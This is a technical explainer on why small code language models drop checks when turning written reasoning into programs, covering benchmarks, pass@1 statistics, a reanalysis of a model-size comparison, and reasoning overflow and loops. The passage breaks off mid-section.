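# Why small language models leave out steps when they turn reasoning into code

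## Small code models, written reasoning and how programs are tested

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. People often have it write out its reasoning before writing the program. Small models, those with up to about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), often write programs that follow most of the reasoning but leave out the last step. For example, a model asked to average a list of prices might reason that the program should add up the prices, divide by how many there are, and return zero if the list is empty. The program adds and divides but doesn't check for an empty list, so when given one it divides by zero and crashes. Other programs read one place past the end of a list, or compare a number with a piece of text.

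When a small model leaves a check out of a program, the usual explanation is that it lacks the capacity to carry a whole plan into code. But the model may also have stopped reasoning too soon, its training may have contained few programs with such checks, or the plan may have lacked the check. Deciding between these explanations requires some background on how a model produces text, who wrote the reasoning in a given experiment, and what a test score can detect.

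### Tokens and budgets

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a symbol such as a bracket. It writes a program one token at a time. Given the task and everything written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software running it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For a task *X* and a program *Y*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, write the probability of the whole program as a product over its tokens:

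$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{|Y|} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Nothing in this procedure compares the finished program with the task unless the model writes out a check of its own work.

A reasoning chain, the steps written out in words before the code, is simply more text for the later tokens to depend on. If *C* is the chain, the probability splits roughly in two:

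$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(C \mid X) \cdot P(Y \mid X, C)$$

The first factor covers writing the chain, and the second covers writing the code with the chain in view. A missing check can come from either. For example, the chain may not include a check for an empty list, or the code may leave out that check even though the chain includes it.

Generation stops when the software picks the end-of-sequence token or when the output reaches the token budget, the largest number of tokens the experimenter allows. The end-of-sequence token marks the text as finished, and the model gives it a probability at every position, as it does every other token in its vocabulary. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, allowed 32,000 tokens, which they considered generous. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, worked on a single laptop and allowed three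 of their four models 1,536 tokens each. They allowed the fourth, DeepCoder, 8,192 because it writes long reasoning before it answers. Reasoning and code share the same budget, so a model can use all of it on reasoning and never reach the code, a failure known as overflow.

Both teams generated their first programs by greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token. The same prompt then gives essentially the same program each time, so one run per task is enough to score the model. However, the score does not show what the model would write on a second, more random attempt.

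### What counts as small

Researchers have not agreed on how few parameters a language model must have to count as small. Mahmud and colleagues set the limit at 3 billion (3B) and tested models of 1.5B to 3B. *Using Small Language Models to Reverse-Engineer Machine Learning Pipelines Structures* (2026) counts any model under 8B as small. The models that Twist and colleagues call relatively small range from 7B to 32B. Jin and colleagues used a 7B model and a 32B one in their December 2025 comparison, which prompted much of the discussion of truncated reasoning. *Pairing Matters* (2026) calls models of 10B to 100B "lightweight".

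Part of the disagreement comes from a change in design. A dense model uses every parameter to compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters, called experts, so it has two sizes. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 30B parameters in total and about 3B active for any one token. The active number largely determines how much computing each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the model needs. Jain (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, calls this model small because of its active parameters, though its total is far above the 3B and 8B limits that the stricter studies set.

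新浪科技's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026), a review on a Chinese technology news site, describes MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a model with 15B parameters in total and about 2.5B active. A phone with only about 3 gigabytes of available memory cannot hold all the model's experts at once and has to load them as they are needed, but it still produces 30 tokens a second. It is unclear which size better reflects the model's capacity, since a model can store what it has learned across all its parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token.

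People use small models, though they are weaker, for practical reasons. Mahmud and colleagues say these models run on a laptop's graphics chip, keep code and requirements on the owner's premises and cost little per call. Cornelißen (2026), in *MiniCPM5-2B*, argues that they protect privacy in work under European data protection law because the data never leave the machine. Researchers also use open models because they show their full reasoning. According to *ISA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about processor instructions, closed models expose only limited and edited versions.

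Saving money is a weaker reason to use a small code model than it seems. Jain had a large model, Claude Opus 5.5, either write code itself or delegate the writing to a small model on a laptop. In both studies that made this comparison, the large model cost less per working result when it wrote the code itself. Jain's figures leave out the cost of running the laptop, which would widen the gap.

### Who writes the reasoning chain

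The simplest way to get a reasoning chain is to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The same model then writes both the chain and the code, and the chain has no set form. In self-planning, the model breaks the task into ordered subtasks before writing any code. A structured chain of thought (SCoT) follows a fixed template built from the parts of a program, which are sequential steps, branches and loops. For the price example, it would have a loop to add the prices and a branch for the empty list.

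In the original self-planning method, one model writes both the plan and the code. Jin and colleagues kept the name but had another model, GPT-5-Mini, write the plans, with three worked examples in its prompt to show the form. They did the same for SCoT, so in both cases the code-writing model worked from a supplied plan. They describe the SCoT template in two different ways. In one place its slots are sequence, branch and loop, and in another they are problem analysis, algorithm design, edge case handling and implementation. Only the second version has a slot for the kind of check that small models leave out.

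Reasoning models, the newest kind, are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before every answer, with a tag at each end. Twist and colleagues count everything before the closing tag as reasoning and the rest as the answer. They can also switch the reasoning off by inserting an empty chain, so that the model starts directly on the answer. Jin and colleagues gave the models under test chains written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. These chains took 2,000 to 7,000 tokens per problem, compared with 200 to 700 for the plans and structured chains.

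| Source of the reasoning | Form of the chain | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | None | No one |
| "Let's think step by step" | Free | The code-writing model |
| Self-planning in Jin and colleagues | Ordered subtasks | GPT-5-Mini |
| SCoT in Jin and colleagues | Fixed template | GPT-5-Mini |
| Long reasoning in Jin and colleagues | Free, with self-correction | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reasoning models in Twist and colleagues | Free, between tags | The code-writing model |
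| Short explanations in Mahmud and colleagues | 3 to 6 steps for each function | The code-writing model |

What we can conclude from a missing step depends on which model wrote the reasoning. If GPT-5-Mini wrote a plan that includes a check for an empty list and a 7B model's program lacks it, the small model dropped the check when turning the plan into code. It did not cut its own reasoning short, because GPT-5-Mini wrote the plan. If the small model also wrote the reasoning, someone has to read that reasoning to tell where the check was lost.

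### Tests and pass@1

Researchers judge a program by running it on prepared inputs and comparing the results with known answers. The model does not see these tests, hence the name hidden tests. The standard score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which the first program generated passes every test. For *N* tasks,

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\text{code}_i \text{ passes all tests}\}$$

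where the term in the sum is 1 for a program that passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Four collections of tasks supply most of the scores in this field:

- HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function to complete and seven or eight tests.
- MBPP has 974 entry-level Python tasks by crowdworkers, with about three tests each.
- BigCodeBench has 1,140 longer Python tasks that call on many software libraries, with five or six tests each.
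- LiveCodeBench collects recent competitive-programming problems, to reduce the chance that a model met them in training.

Because pass@1 scores each program all or nothing, it can exaggerate an omission or miss it. If a test uses an empty list, a program that lacks only the empty-list check gets the same zero as one that is wrong from the first line. But if none of the three tests on an MBPP task uses an empty list, the faulty program passes. Counting omitted checks therefore requires reading the code or writing tests aimed at them.

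A program may also fail for reasons that have little to do with its logic. In one of Jain's experiments, the small model's code had to keep the original's exact parameter names, and the procedure rejected 36 programs only because the model had dropped an underscore at the start of a name. Jain later ran those 36 against the hidden tests, and 19 passed unchanged. Mahmud and colleagues ran no tests. They call a set of functions usable if it compiles and none of the planned functions is left unimplemented, which is a much weaker standard than correctness.

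### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, their scores are not independent, because an easy task is easy for both. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, deals with this by looking only at the tasks on which the two disagree. Jin and colleagues' HumanEval results for a 7B and a 32B model with the same structured chains make a handy example. The 7B model passed 141 of the 164 tasks (86.0%) and the 32B model passed 149 (90.9%). The larger model alone passed 13 tasks and the smaller alone passed 5, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

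| | 32B passes | 32B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 7B passes | 136 | 5 |
| 7B fails | 13 | 10 |

The test drops the 146 tasks on which both models had the same outcome, because they don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the remaining 18 tasks would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that 18 fair tosses split 13 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, is about 0.096. Researchers usually require a chance below 0.05 before they rule out luck, so by that standard luck could explain this gap of nearly five points. A quick approximation leads to the same conclusion, since (13 − 5)² / 18 is about 3.6, which is below the threshold of 3.84.

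The number of tasks each model wins matters as much as the difference between those numbers. If the larger model had won 8 tasks and lost none, the difference in pass@1 would have been the same, but the probability would have been about 0.008. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a report gives only the two percentages.

### Small code models at the end of 2026

The models in the main studies are at least a generation old. Jin and colleagues used models available in mid-2025, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder from 2024. Mahmud and colleagues ran the 1.5B and 3B versions of that family, and all seven models in the overflow study came out in 2025. *Puro-2B* (2026), an account of training a model on a small budget, has a comparison group of models of about 2B that includes Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 as well as Qwen2.5. Older models do remain in use, and *ISA-Bench* included Qwen2.5-Coder in September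 2026.

It is hard to say how much better the new models are at code. LLM Reference's *qwen3.5 9b*, a page that collects scores from elsewhere, gives Qwen3.5-9B 65.6% on LiveCodeBench, but published figures for this model disagree, so this one should be treated as rough. MiniCPM5-2B, a dense model of 2.5B parameters from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, appeared on September 7, 2026. Cornelißen reports the developer's own average of 53.9 over 34 benchmarks, against 51.1 for the best rival in its comparison, though only some of the 34 concern code. According to a December 2026 article by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the larger MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scored 11 on a general index of ability, the highest of any open model with under 4B active parameters. A 30B model from Meta scored 6.

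Developers of larger models have meanwhile moved on to other tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, notes that recent releases report results on SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks. 凤凰网科技's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026) reports that Alibaba's dense Qwen3.8-27B scored 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro in August 2026 and that a compressed version runs on a consumer graphics card. That is a strong result for a model someone can run at home, but 27B parameters is well above the size range discussed here.

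Jain's trials, which used models with about 3B active parameters, are closer to everyday work. On a first set of tasks, a compressed Qwen3-Coder produced working code in 12 of 15 attempts under one arrangement and 14 of 15 under another. On a second set, which had strict rules about the form of the answer, the same kind of model passed none of 45 attempts and Nemotron Cascade 2 passed 12. Claude Opus 5.5, writing the code itself, passed every completed trial in both sets. The strict rules caused some of the failures on the second set, as the dropped underscores show, but clearly not all of them.

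The reviewer at 新浪科技 asked MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B to build a web page for recording household expenses. The model restated the seven requirements, wrote 415 lines of code, and then checked that the page would reject an amount that was blank, negative or not a number. Those checks worked, but the delete button did nothing. The program stored each record's ID as a number and the button passed it as text, so the two never matched. When told of the fault, the model found and fixed it in 30 seconds.

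## Small and large models given the same plan

In a December 2025 study, Jin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of model size by giving a small model and a larger one from the same family the same written plan and comparing their programs. The comparison is needed because one faulty program from a small model does not show that the model's size caused the fault. The often-repeated claim that small models truncate their reasoning comes from this experiment.

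### Design and results

Jin and colleagues tested three pairs of models. The first was GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5, both closed models from OpenAI, and the second was the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The third was two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, the larger of which has 16 times as many parameters in total. GPT-5-Mini wrote a structured chain of thought for each task, and every model wrote a Python program from it. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and two other collections of short Python problems, CodeHarmony and OpenEval.

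Jin and colleagues kept only the tasks that exactly one model of a pair passed, to find cases where size might have made the difference. That left 174 split results. Only the larger model passed in 117 of them, about two-thirds, and only the smaller passed in the other 57. Each cell below gives the number of tasks that only the larger model passed, followed by the number that only the smaller passed.

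| Collection | GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B and 32B | Qwen3 30B and 480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeHarmony | 10 / 5 | 8 / 1 | 6 / 3 |
| HumanEval | 10 / 3 | 13 / 5 | 6 / 3 |
| MBPP | 18 / 4 | 22 / 13 | 5 / 9 |
| OpenEval | 8 / 2 | 7 / 4 | 4 / 5 |
| All four | 46 / 14 | 50 / 23 | 21 / 20 |

They then inspected the 174 cases by hand and sorted the errors into three main classes, with 8 cases left over:

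- Type or boundary errors (107 cases): the program mishandles a data type, a list index or an edge condition, and crashes.
- Reasoning-execution misalignment (37 cases): the reasoning is correct but the code does not match it, typically because of a missing import, an inconsistent variable name or a wrong function signature.
- Logic divergence (22 cases): the program runs without crashing but is incomplete. For example, it ignores an edge case or returns too early.

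One case illustrates each class. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B left out the final check when looking for the second-smallest number in a list (logic divergence). GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote past the end of a list while inserting an element (type or boundary error). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used Python's math module without importing it, on a task that the 7B model passed (misalignment).

Jin and colleagues conclude from the second-smallest case that "smaller models truncate reasoning chains before achieving semantic closure". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one program by one model. It also misplaces the fault, because the 7B model implemented only part of GPT-5-Mini's plan, leaving out a check that the plan included.

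### The count for each pair

The split results are closely tied to pass@1. Suppose both models pass *b* tasks, the larger alone passes another *s*, and the smaller alone passes another *l*. The larger model then passes *b* + *s* tasks and the smaller *b* + *l*, so for *N* tasks

$$N \times (\text{pass@1}_{\text{larger}} - \text{pass@1}_{\text{smaller}}) = s - l$$

For Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, the larger model's lead in pass rate (4.87% of 164 tasks) and the excess of small-model failures (13 − 5) both come to 8 tasks. The excess is therefore the same difference counted another way, not separate evidence that the smaller model had trouble following the plan.

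The same equation can be used to check the published figures. MBPP's test set has 500 problems, according to *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of program repair, and Jin and colleagues' pass rates fit that number. Their rates for CodeHarmony and OpenEval fit 153 and 178 tasks. With these sizes, the pass rates agree with the split results in 11 of the 12 cells. The exception is Qwen3 on HumanEval, where the larger model leads by 3 tasks in the split results but by 1 in the pass rates. Together the benchmarks have 995 tasks, which gives 2,985 comparisons over the three pairs. Jin and colleagues give 2,316, which makes disagreement look more common (7.5% of comparisons) than it was (5.8%).

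The overall two-thirds figure hides a large difference between the pairs. McNemar's test works for each pair once the four collections are pooled, much as *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) pools medium and hard tasks before testing whether one model's review improves another's code. Luck alone would produce a split as uneven as 46 to 14 less than once in 10,000 trials, and one as uneven as 50 to 23 about twice in 1,000. But the Qwen3 pair split 21 to 20, as evenly as 41 cases allow, and shows no advantage of size, although its larger model has 16 times the parameters. The smaller model passed 639 tasks and the larger 638.

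Jin and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 result arises because extremely large models overinterpret a plan and add optimizations that break the program. They cite MBPP, where the smaller model alone passed 9 tasks and the larger alone passed 5. But two equally good models would split 14 tasks at least that unevenly about 42% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most of the individual collections are too small to give a clear result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 8 points on HumanEval for the difference to be statistically significant. At the higher accuracy of the Qwen2.5 pair, the same formula gives about 5 points, just above the gap that Jin and colleagues found. Only 2 of the 12 cells in the table, GPT on MBPP and Qwen2.5 on CodeHarmony, have p-values below the usual threshold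 of 0.05. With 12 tests, some low p-values are likely by chance, and neither result remains significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a standard adjustment for running many tests. The pooled results for the GPT and Qwen2.5 pairs remain significant after the correction.

Small changes in how a model is run can also change its score. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, tested the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B while changing only the number format, the batch size or the type of GPU. The standard deviation of its pass@1 was 0.6 to 2.6 points on HumanEval and 1.1 to 3.1 points on MBPP, depending on which they changed. The MBPP range is equivalent to about 6 to 16 of 500 tasks, and the two Qwen2.5-Coder models were only 9 tasks apart on MBPP. Some of the 174 splits may therefore be tasks that a model would pass on one machine and fail on another.

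Jin and colleagues give a single score for each model on each collection and don't report how much it varies between runs. They say they kept sampling settings consistent across prompting methods within each model. That helps when comparing prompting methods, but this experiment compares models, and their settings may have differed.

### How well the pairs isolate size

Jin and colleagues say that the models in each pair share the same architecture, training objectives and instruction format, so that only size differs. This comes closest to being true for Qwen2.5-Coder. According to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), the 7B and 32B models have the same basic design and vocabulary, and both trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The larger model is wider, representing each token with 5,120 numbers instead of 3,584, and has 40 query heads instead of 28. The pair is thus a fair test of size.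 The larger model, with 4.6 times the parameters, passed 605 of the 995 tasks, compared with 578 for the smaller model, a gain of 2.7 percentage points.

The GPT pair is a poor test because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this, but elsewhere in the paper they list GPT-3.5 among models under 10B. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) offers some support for that. It analyzed nearly 6,000 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs and found that the model probably represents each token with 4,096 numbers, which is typical of models with about 7B parameters. The 7B figure is only a guess about the active parameters, and OpenAI may have changed the model since.

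GPT-5 also differs from GPT-3.5 in more than size. It is a reasoning model, and OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5* lists four levels of reasoning effort, from minimal to high. GPT-5 can therefore work through a problem itself before answering, even when its prompt includes GPT-5-Mini's plan. Its advantage could come from that reasoning, from newer training or from size, and the experiment cannot separate them. This pair accounts for 46 of the 117 cases in which only the larger model passed.

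The smaller Qwen3 model is small only in active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes it, the model uses 8 of its 128 experts per token. It stores more than four times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but uses fewer than half as many per token. With plans, it passed 639 tasks, more than the dense 32B model. This pair showed no size effect, but that may be weak evidence about models that are small in both total and active parameters.

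### Tasks that both models failed

Jin and colleagues set aside the tasks on which the models agreed, which excluded most of the failures. The three smaller models failed 1,164 times across the four collections, and the larger partner succeeded in only 117 of those cases. The error classes therefore describe about a tenth of the small models' failures, and this tenth isn't a random sample because it includes only tasks that the larger partner solved. The count leaves out any checks that the small models omitted on tasks their larger partners also failed.

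The number of shared failures is surprisingly high. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed 227 of the 500 MBPP tasks, and GPT-5 solved only 18 of those. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, when two models have similar ability, the share of tasks that one solves and the other fails is roughly the accuracy times one minus the accuracy. At 54% accuracy on MBPP, that would be about 125 tasks. The three pairs in this experiment had different results on only 22, 35 and 14 tasks.

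GPT-5 passes 94.5% of HumanEval, so it is odd that it fails more than 40% of MBPP, a set of entry-level problems. Poor plans are unlikely to be the reason, because it scored 58.0% without a plan and 57.4% with one. Unclear tasks are a more likely reason. *Dr. Boot* describes the typical MBPP problem as a single sentence and notes that the tests are part of the prompt. A model that does not see the tests may have to guess whether a function should return a list or a tuple, and a wrong guess looks like a type error.

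The tests may also be wrong. *Less is More* (2024), which introduced CodeHarmony, describes using GPT-4o and Gemini to generate its tests. If a test expects the wrong answer, a correct program fails whatever the size of the model that wrote it.

### What the plan changed

The study's main results include each model's score without a plan, so readers can see how the plan changed the gap between small and large models. The table shows the number of tasks passed out of 995, calculated from the pass rates.

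| Pair | Smaller, no plan | Larger, no plan | Smaller, with plan | Larger, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 | 560 | 642 | 604 | 636 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 32B | 576 | 623 | 578 | 605 |
| Qwen3 30B and 480B | 612 | 660 | 639 | 638 |

The plan narrowed the gap between the smaller and larger model in every pair, from 82 tasks to 32 for GPT, from 47 to 27 for Qwen2.5, and from 48 to zero for Qwen3. All three smaller models did better with the plan, and all three larger ones did worse. If the main weakness of small models were turning a plan into code, we would expect the plan to help them less than it helps large models. The larger models had less room to improve, but that does not explain why they got worse.

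A more likely explanation is that small models struggle partly with working out what to write, which the plan provides. A large model can often find its own approach, and a plan may lead it to use a worse one. The evidence is weakest for the 7B model, which had a negligible overall gain of 2 tasks. With the plan, it passed 13 more tasks on HumanEval and 11 more on OpenEval, but 22 fewer on MBPP.

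### Which errors are typical of small models

Jin and colleagues note that small models made 71 of the 107 type and boundary errors, and take this as a sign of limited capacity. But small models also account for most of the failures in the sample, so they would make most of the errors even in a class unrelated to model size. A better comparison is the share of small models' failures that falls into each class against the same share for large models.

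| Error class | Share of smaller models' 119 failures | Share of larger models' 55 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Type or boundary error | 71 (59.7%) | 36 (65.5%) |
| Reasoning-execution misalignment | 32 (26.9%) | 5 (9.1%) |
| Logic divergence | 10 (8.4%) | 12 (21.8%) |
| Other | 6 (5.0%) | 2 (3.6%) |

Type and boundary errors are about equally common in small and large models. Only misalignment is distinctly a small-model fault, making up nearly three times as large a share of their failures. Logic divergence, the class that includes "truncation", makes up a larger share of the large models' failures, and they also have slightly more such cases in absolute numbers. Jin and colleagues notice this too and say that logical completeness seems to depend on more than scale, which is hard to reconcile with their general statement that small models truncate reasoning.

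In a two-proportion test, the differences in misalignment and logic divergence each have a p-value of about 0.01, and the difference in type and boundary errors has a p-value of about 0.5. These values are approximate because the same task can appear under more than one pair.

In this table, the smaller models have 119 failures and the larger ones 55, but the earlier split results gave 117 and 57. Two failures seem to have moved from the larger models to the smaller ones, and Jin and colleagues do not explain why. The discrepancy is too small to change the pattern. Even if both were misalignment errors that belonged to the larger models, misalignment would still make up 25.6% of the smaller models' failures and 12.3% of the larger models'.

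How the errors are classified is a bigger problem for estimating how often small models omit checks. Jin and colleagues separate logic divergence from type and boundary errors largely by whether the program crashes. The price-averaging program crashes because it doesn't check for an empty list, so it would count as a boundary error. The program for the second-smallest number also lacks a check, but it returns a wrong value instead of crashing, so it counts as logic divergence. A missing check can therefore fall into either class, and the table does not show how many of the 107 type and boundary errors began with one.

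The sorting also depends on human judgment. In describing the inspection, Jin and colleagues do not say how many people read the programs or how often they agreed. There were only 22 cases of logic divergence, so a second reader who sorted four or five of them differently could noticeably change the comparison.

The experiment also does not test the small models' own reasoning, although Jin and colleagues make this unclear when they describe the 32B model in the missing-import case as generating its own reasoning. Writing the plan may be harder for a small model than turning it into code. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Chain-of-Thought in Neural Code Generation* that most models under 10B could not produce high-quality reasoning chains themselves, though small models have improved since then.

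## Reasoning that stops before the code is written

The small models in Jin and colleagues' experiment worked from plans they were given. A small model that writes its own reasoning can lose a step in three ways. It can run out of tokens before it finishes reasoning (overflow), stop reasoning before it has covered everything the task requires (early ending), or finish reasoning but leave part of it out of the program (partial implementation). "Truncated reasoning" could describe any of these, but they have different causes and remedies.

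### Telling the three failures apart

A reader can tell the failures apart by asking three questions in order. Did the model produce the tag that closes its reasoning? Does the reasoning cover every requirement of the task? Does the code implement every step of the reasoning?

| Failure | Closing tag produced | Chain covers the task | Code covers the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow | No | Makes no difference | There is no code |
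| Early ending | Yes | No | Often yes |
| Partial implementation | Yes | Yes | No |

For example, suppose a function must return the second-smallest distinct value in a list, or None, Python's empty value, if there isn't one. A full chain of reasoning would include removing duplicates, returning None if fewer than two values remain, and otherwise sorting the values and returning the second. A list of two 4s tests the rule about None because it has only one distinct value.

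In an overflow, the model might conclude that two 4s have no second-smallest value, then recheck that conclusion with the same argument until it runs out of tokens. The chain may contain a correct function that the model never submits. In an early ending, the model plans to remove duplicates, sort the values and return the second, then stops reasoning. The program follows that plan and crashes on two 4s. In a partial implementation, the chain includes the rule about None but the program leaves it out. This program can be identical to the one from the early ending, so only the chain shows which failure occurred.

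By this test, Jin and colleagues' example of truncation was a partial implementation, because the supplied plan included the missing check.

Software can check for the closing tag, but someone has to judge whether the chain covers the task, and readers may disagree about what a loosely worded task requires. One output can also fail in two ways if the chain omits one requirement and the code drops another. A closing tag doesn't always mean that the reasoning has ended. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, point out that when software forces a model to close its reasoning at an unusual point, the model may continue reasoning in its answer.

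Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, automatically sort chains into four groups. A truncated chain starts but never closes, which corresponds closely to overflow. An empty chain has tags with nothing between them, and a missing chain has no identifiable reasoning. Empty and missing chains are extreme forms of early ending if the task needed reasoning. Every other chain counts as valid, even if it closes after covering half the task, so this method misses ordinary early endings.

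### Reasoning that fills the budget

To measure overflow, Twist and colleagues treat an output *y* as a reasoning part $y_r$ followed by an answer part $y_a$, with a token budget *B*. The output overflows when

$$|y| = B \;\wedge\; |y_r| = B \;\wedge\; |y_a| = 0$$

The bars denote length in tokens, and ∧ means "and". The condition is met when the output has reached the budget, all of it is reasoning, and there is no answer. A very long chain that ends in an answer does not meet it.

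They tested seven reasoning models with a budget of 32,000 tokens. Three were Qwen3 models of 8B, 14B and 32B, which allow a comparison of sizes within one family. The others were Llama-R1-8B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning; OLMo3-7B, from the research institute Ai2; and two 7B models from NVIDIA, OpenReason for general reasoning and CodeReason for code.

Each model attempted 3,789 tasks in six benchmark settings. Four involve writing programs: BigCodeBench, EvalPlus (which adds tests to HumanEval and MBPP), and two sets of programming-contest problems, LiveCodeBench and CodeContests. In the other two, both from CRUXEval, the model is given a short function and must either predict the output or find an input that produces a stated output.

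Most models rarely overflowed on EvalPlus, although OpenReason-7B did on 27.7% of tasks. Overflow was much more common on the contest problems, and more than half of the outputs never reached an answer for several combinations of model and benchmark. Program length does not seem to be the main cause, since Llama-R1-8B and both NVIDIA models often overflowed when finding an input for a CRUXEval function, which takes only a short answer. Working backwards from an output requires a search, as many contest problems do, and a model can keep searching indefinitely.

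Within the Qwen3 family, overflow fell sharply with size on every benchmark. Qwen3-8B overflowed on 21.4% of tasks, averaged over the six settings, while Qwen3-32B almost never overflowed on EvalPlus, BigCodeBench or CRUXEval. However, models of similar size also differed widely. Even with its best prompt, CodeReason-7B overflowed on more than 45% of tasks, over twice the rate of Qwen3-8B with no special prompt. Their training must account for much of this difference.

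A task scores zero when the model's reasoning overflows, so a model that overflows often may do as well with reasoning switched off. OLMo3-7B performed similarly or better without reasoning on several benchmarks. Qwen3-32B, which usually reached an answer, gained 25 percentage points from reasoning on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests.

### Reasoning loops

Most overflow comes from loops, in which the model keeps repeating a passage. Twist and colleagues detected loops by searching each chain for an earlier copy of its last 64 characters. They took the distance between the two copies as the length of one cycle and followed the pattern backwards until it broke. They counted a loop only if the repeated text covered at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles.

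By this standard, 94% of overflowed outputs contained a loop. The figure was 62% for OLMo3-7B and between 85% and 100% for the other models. Long outputs reached an answer much more often when they didn't loop. Among outputs with more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning, 22% had no loop. That share rose to 99% among the long outputs that still gave an answer. These percentages imply that about three-quarters of the long outputs without a loop reached an answer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 of those with one.

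The true share of loops may be higher, because the method finds only repeated text. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that loops begin when the reasoning reaches an impasse and that a model repeats an idea in different words before it repeats the text itself. Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, give an example from programming. The task was unclear about what type of object the function would receive or return, and Qwen3-1.7B kept raising the ambiguity, making an assumption and then raising the ambiguity again.

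Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied the causes of looping using problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. When the software nearly always picked the most probable token, a 1.5B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32B one trained the same way looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, whose reasoning it had learned from, looped in 4%. The teacher looped too rarely for its text to explain the small model's rate, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the looping to errors in what the small model learned.

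They explain one such error with a simple model. Suppose that at some point in the training text, the writer goes back over old ground with probability *p* and otherwise takes a useful next step. Going back is easy to learn. The useful step is hard because it varies with the problem, and the model cannot tell which of *n* possible steps is the right one. The best it can do is divide the remaining probability equally among them, which gives each a probability of $(1-p)/n$. Greedy decoding then goes back whenever

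$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

When the probability of going back is *p* = 0.3 and there are *n* = 5 equally likely useful steps, each useful step has a probability of 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore always goes back, even though the training text moved forward 70% of the time. Pipis and colleagues trained a small network to find its way through a graph with five branches, using the same probabilities. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal 5.48% of the time, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded 20% of the time.

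The network was large enough to represent the right solution but did not learn it during training. In other experiments on the same task, Pipis and colleagues got similar loops by making the network too small. A loop alone therefore does not show that a model lacks capacity. Once a loop starts, each repetition tends to raise the probability the model assigns to the next.

Randomness helps models escape loops. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks less probable tokens; at zero, it always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures in these AIME trials, and most developers of reasoning models recommend higher temperatures. Halim and colleagues tried a temperature of zero on coding tasks but ran into timeouts and repetitive reasoning, so they used 0.6 instead.

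Twist and colleagues used a temperature of zero throughout, so their overflow rates are probably higher than users would see with the recommended settings. The difference between small and large models might also shrink at those settings, but it would probably not vanish. Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models still wrote longer chains at high temperatures, even though most of the loops had gone.

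### Getting the model to stop

Twist and colleagues first tried to prevent overflow by adding different instructions to the prompt, such as to reason briefly, to stay within 8,000 tokens, or to plan before writing the solution. The most successful instruction was to briefly consider the inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices instead of reasoning step by step. It cut Qwen3-8B's average overflow from 21.4% to 3.6% with little change in accuracy.

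The same instructions worked poorly on other models. Every instruction made OpenReason-7B overflow more often. Qwen3-32B, which had little overflow to prevent, lost 17 to 19 percentage points of accuracy when asked to be brief or to consider only the main points. Stating a limit of 8,000 tokens had little effect on most models. The effect was clearest in OLMo3-7B, which went over that limit on 22% of tasks instead of 36%.

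Forcing the model to answer was more reliable. The software lets the model reason up to a set number of tokens and then adds the closing tag itself, so the model has to begin its answer, using whatever remains of the 32,000 tokens. Twist and colleagues tried limits from zero to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000.

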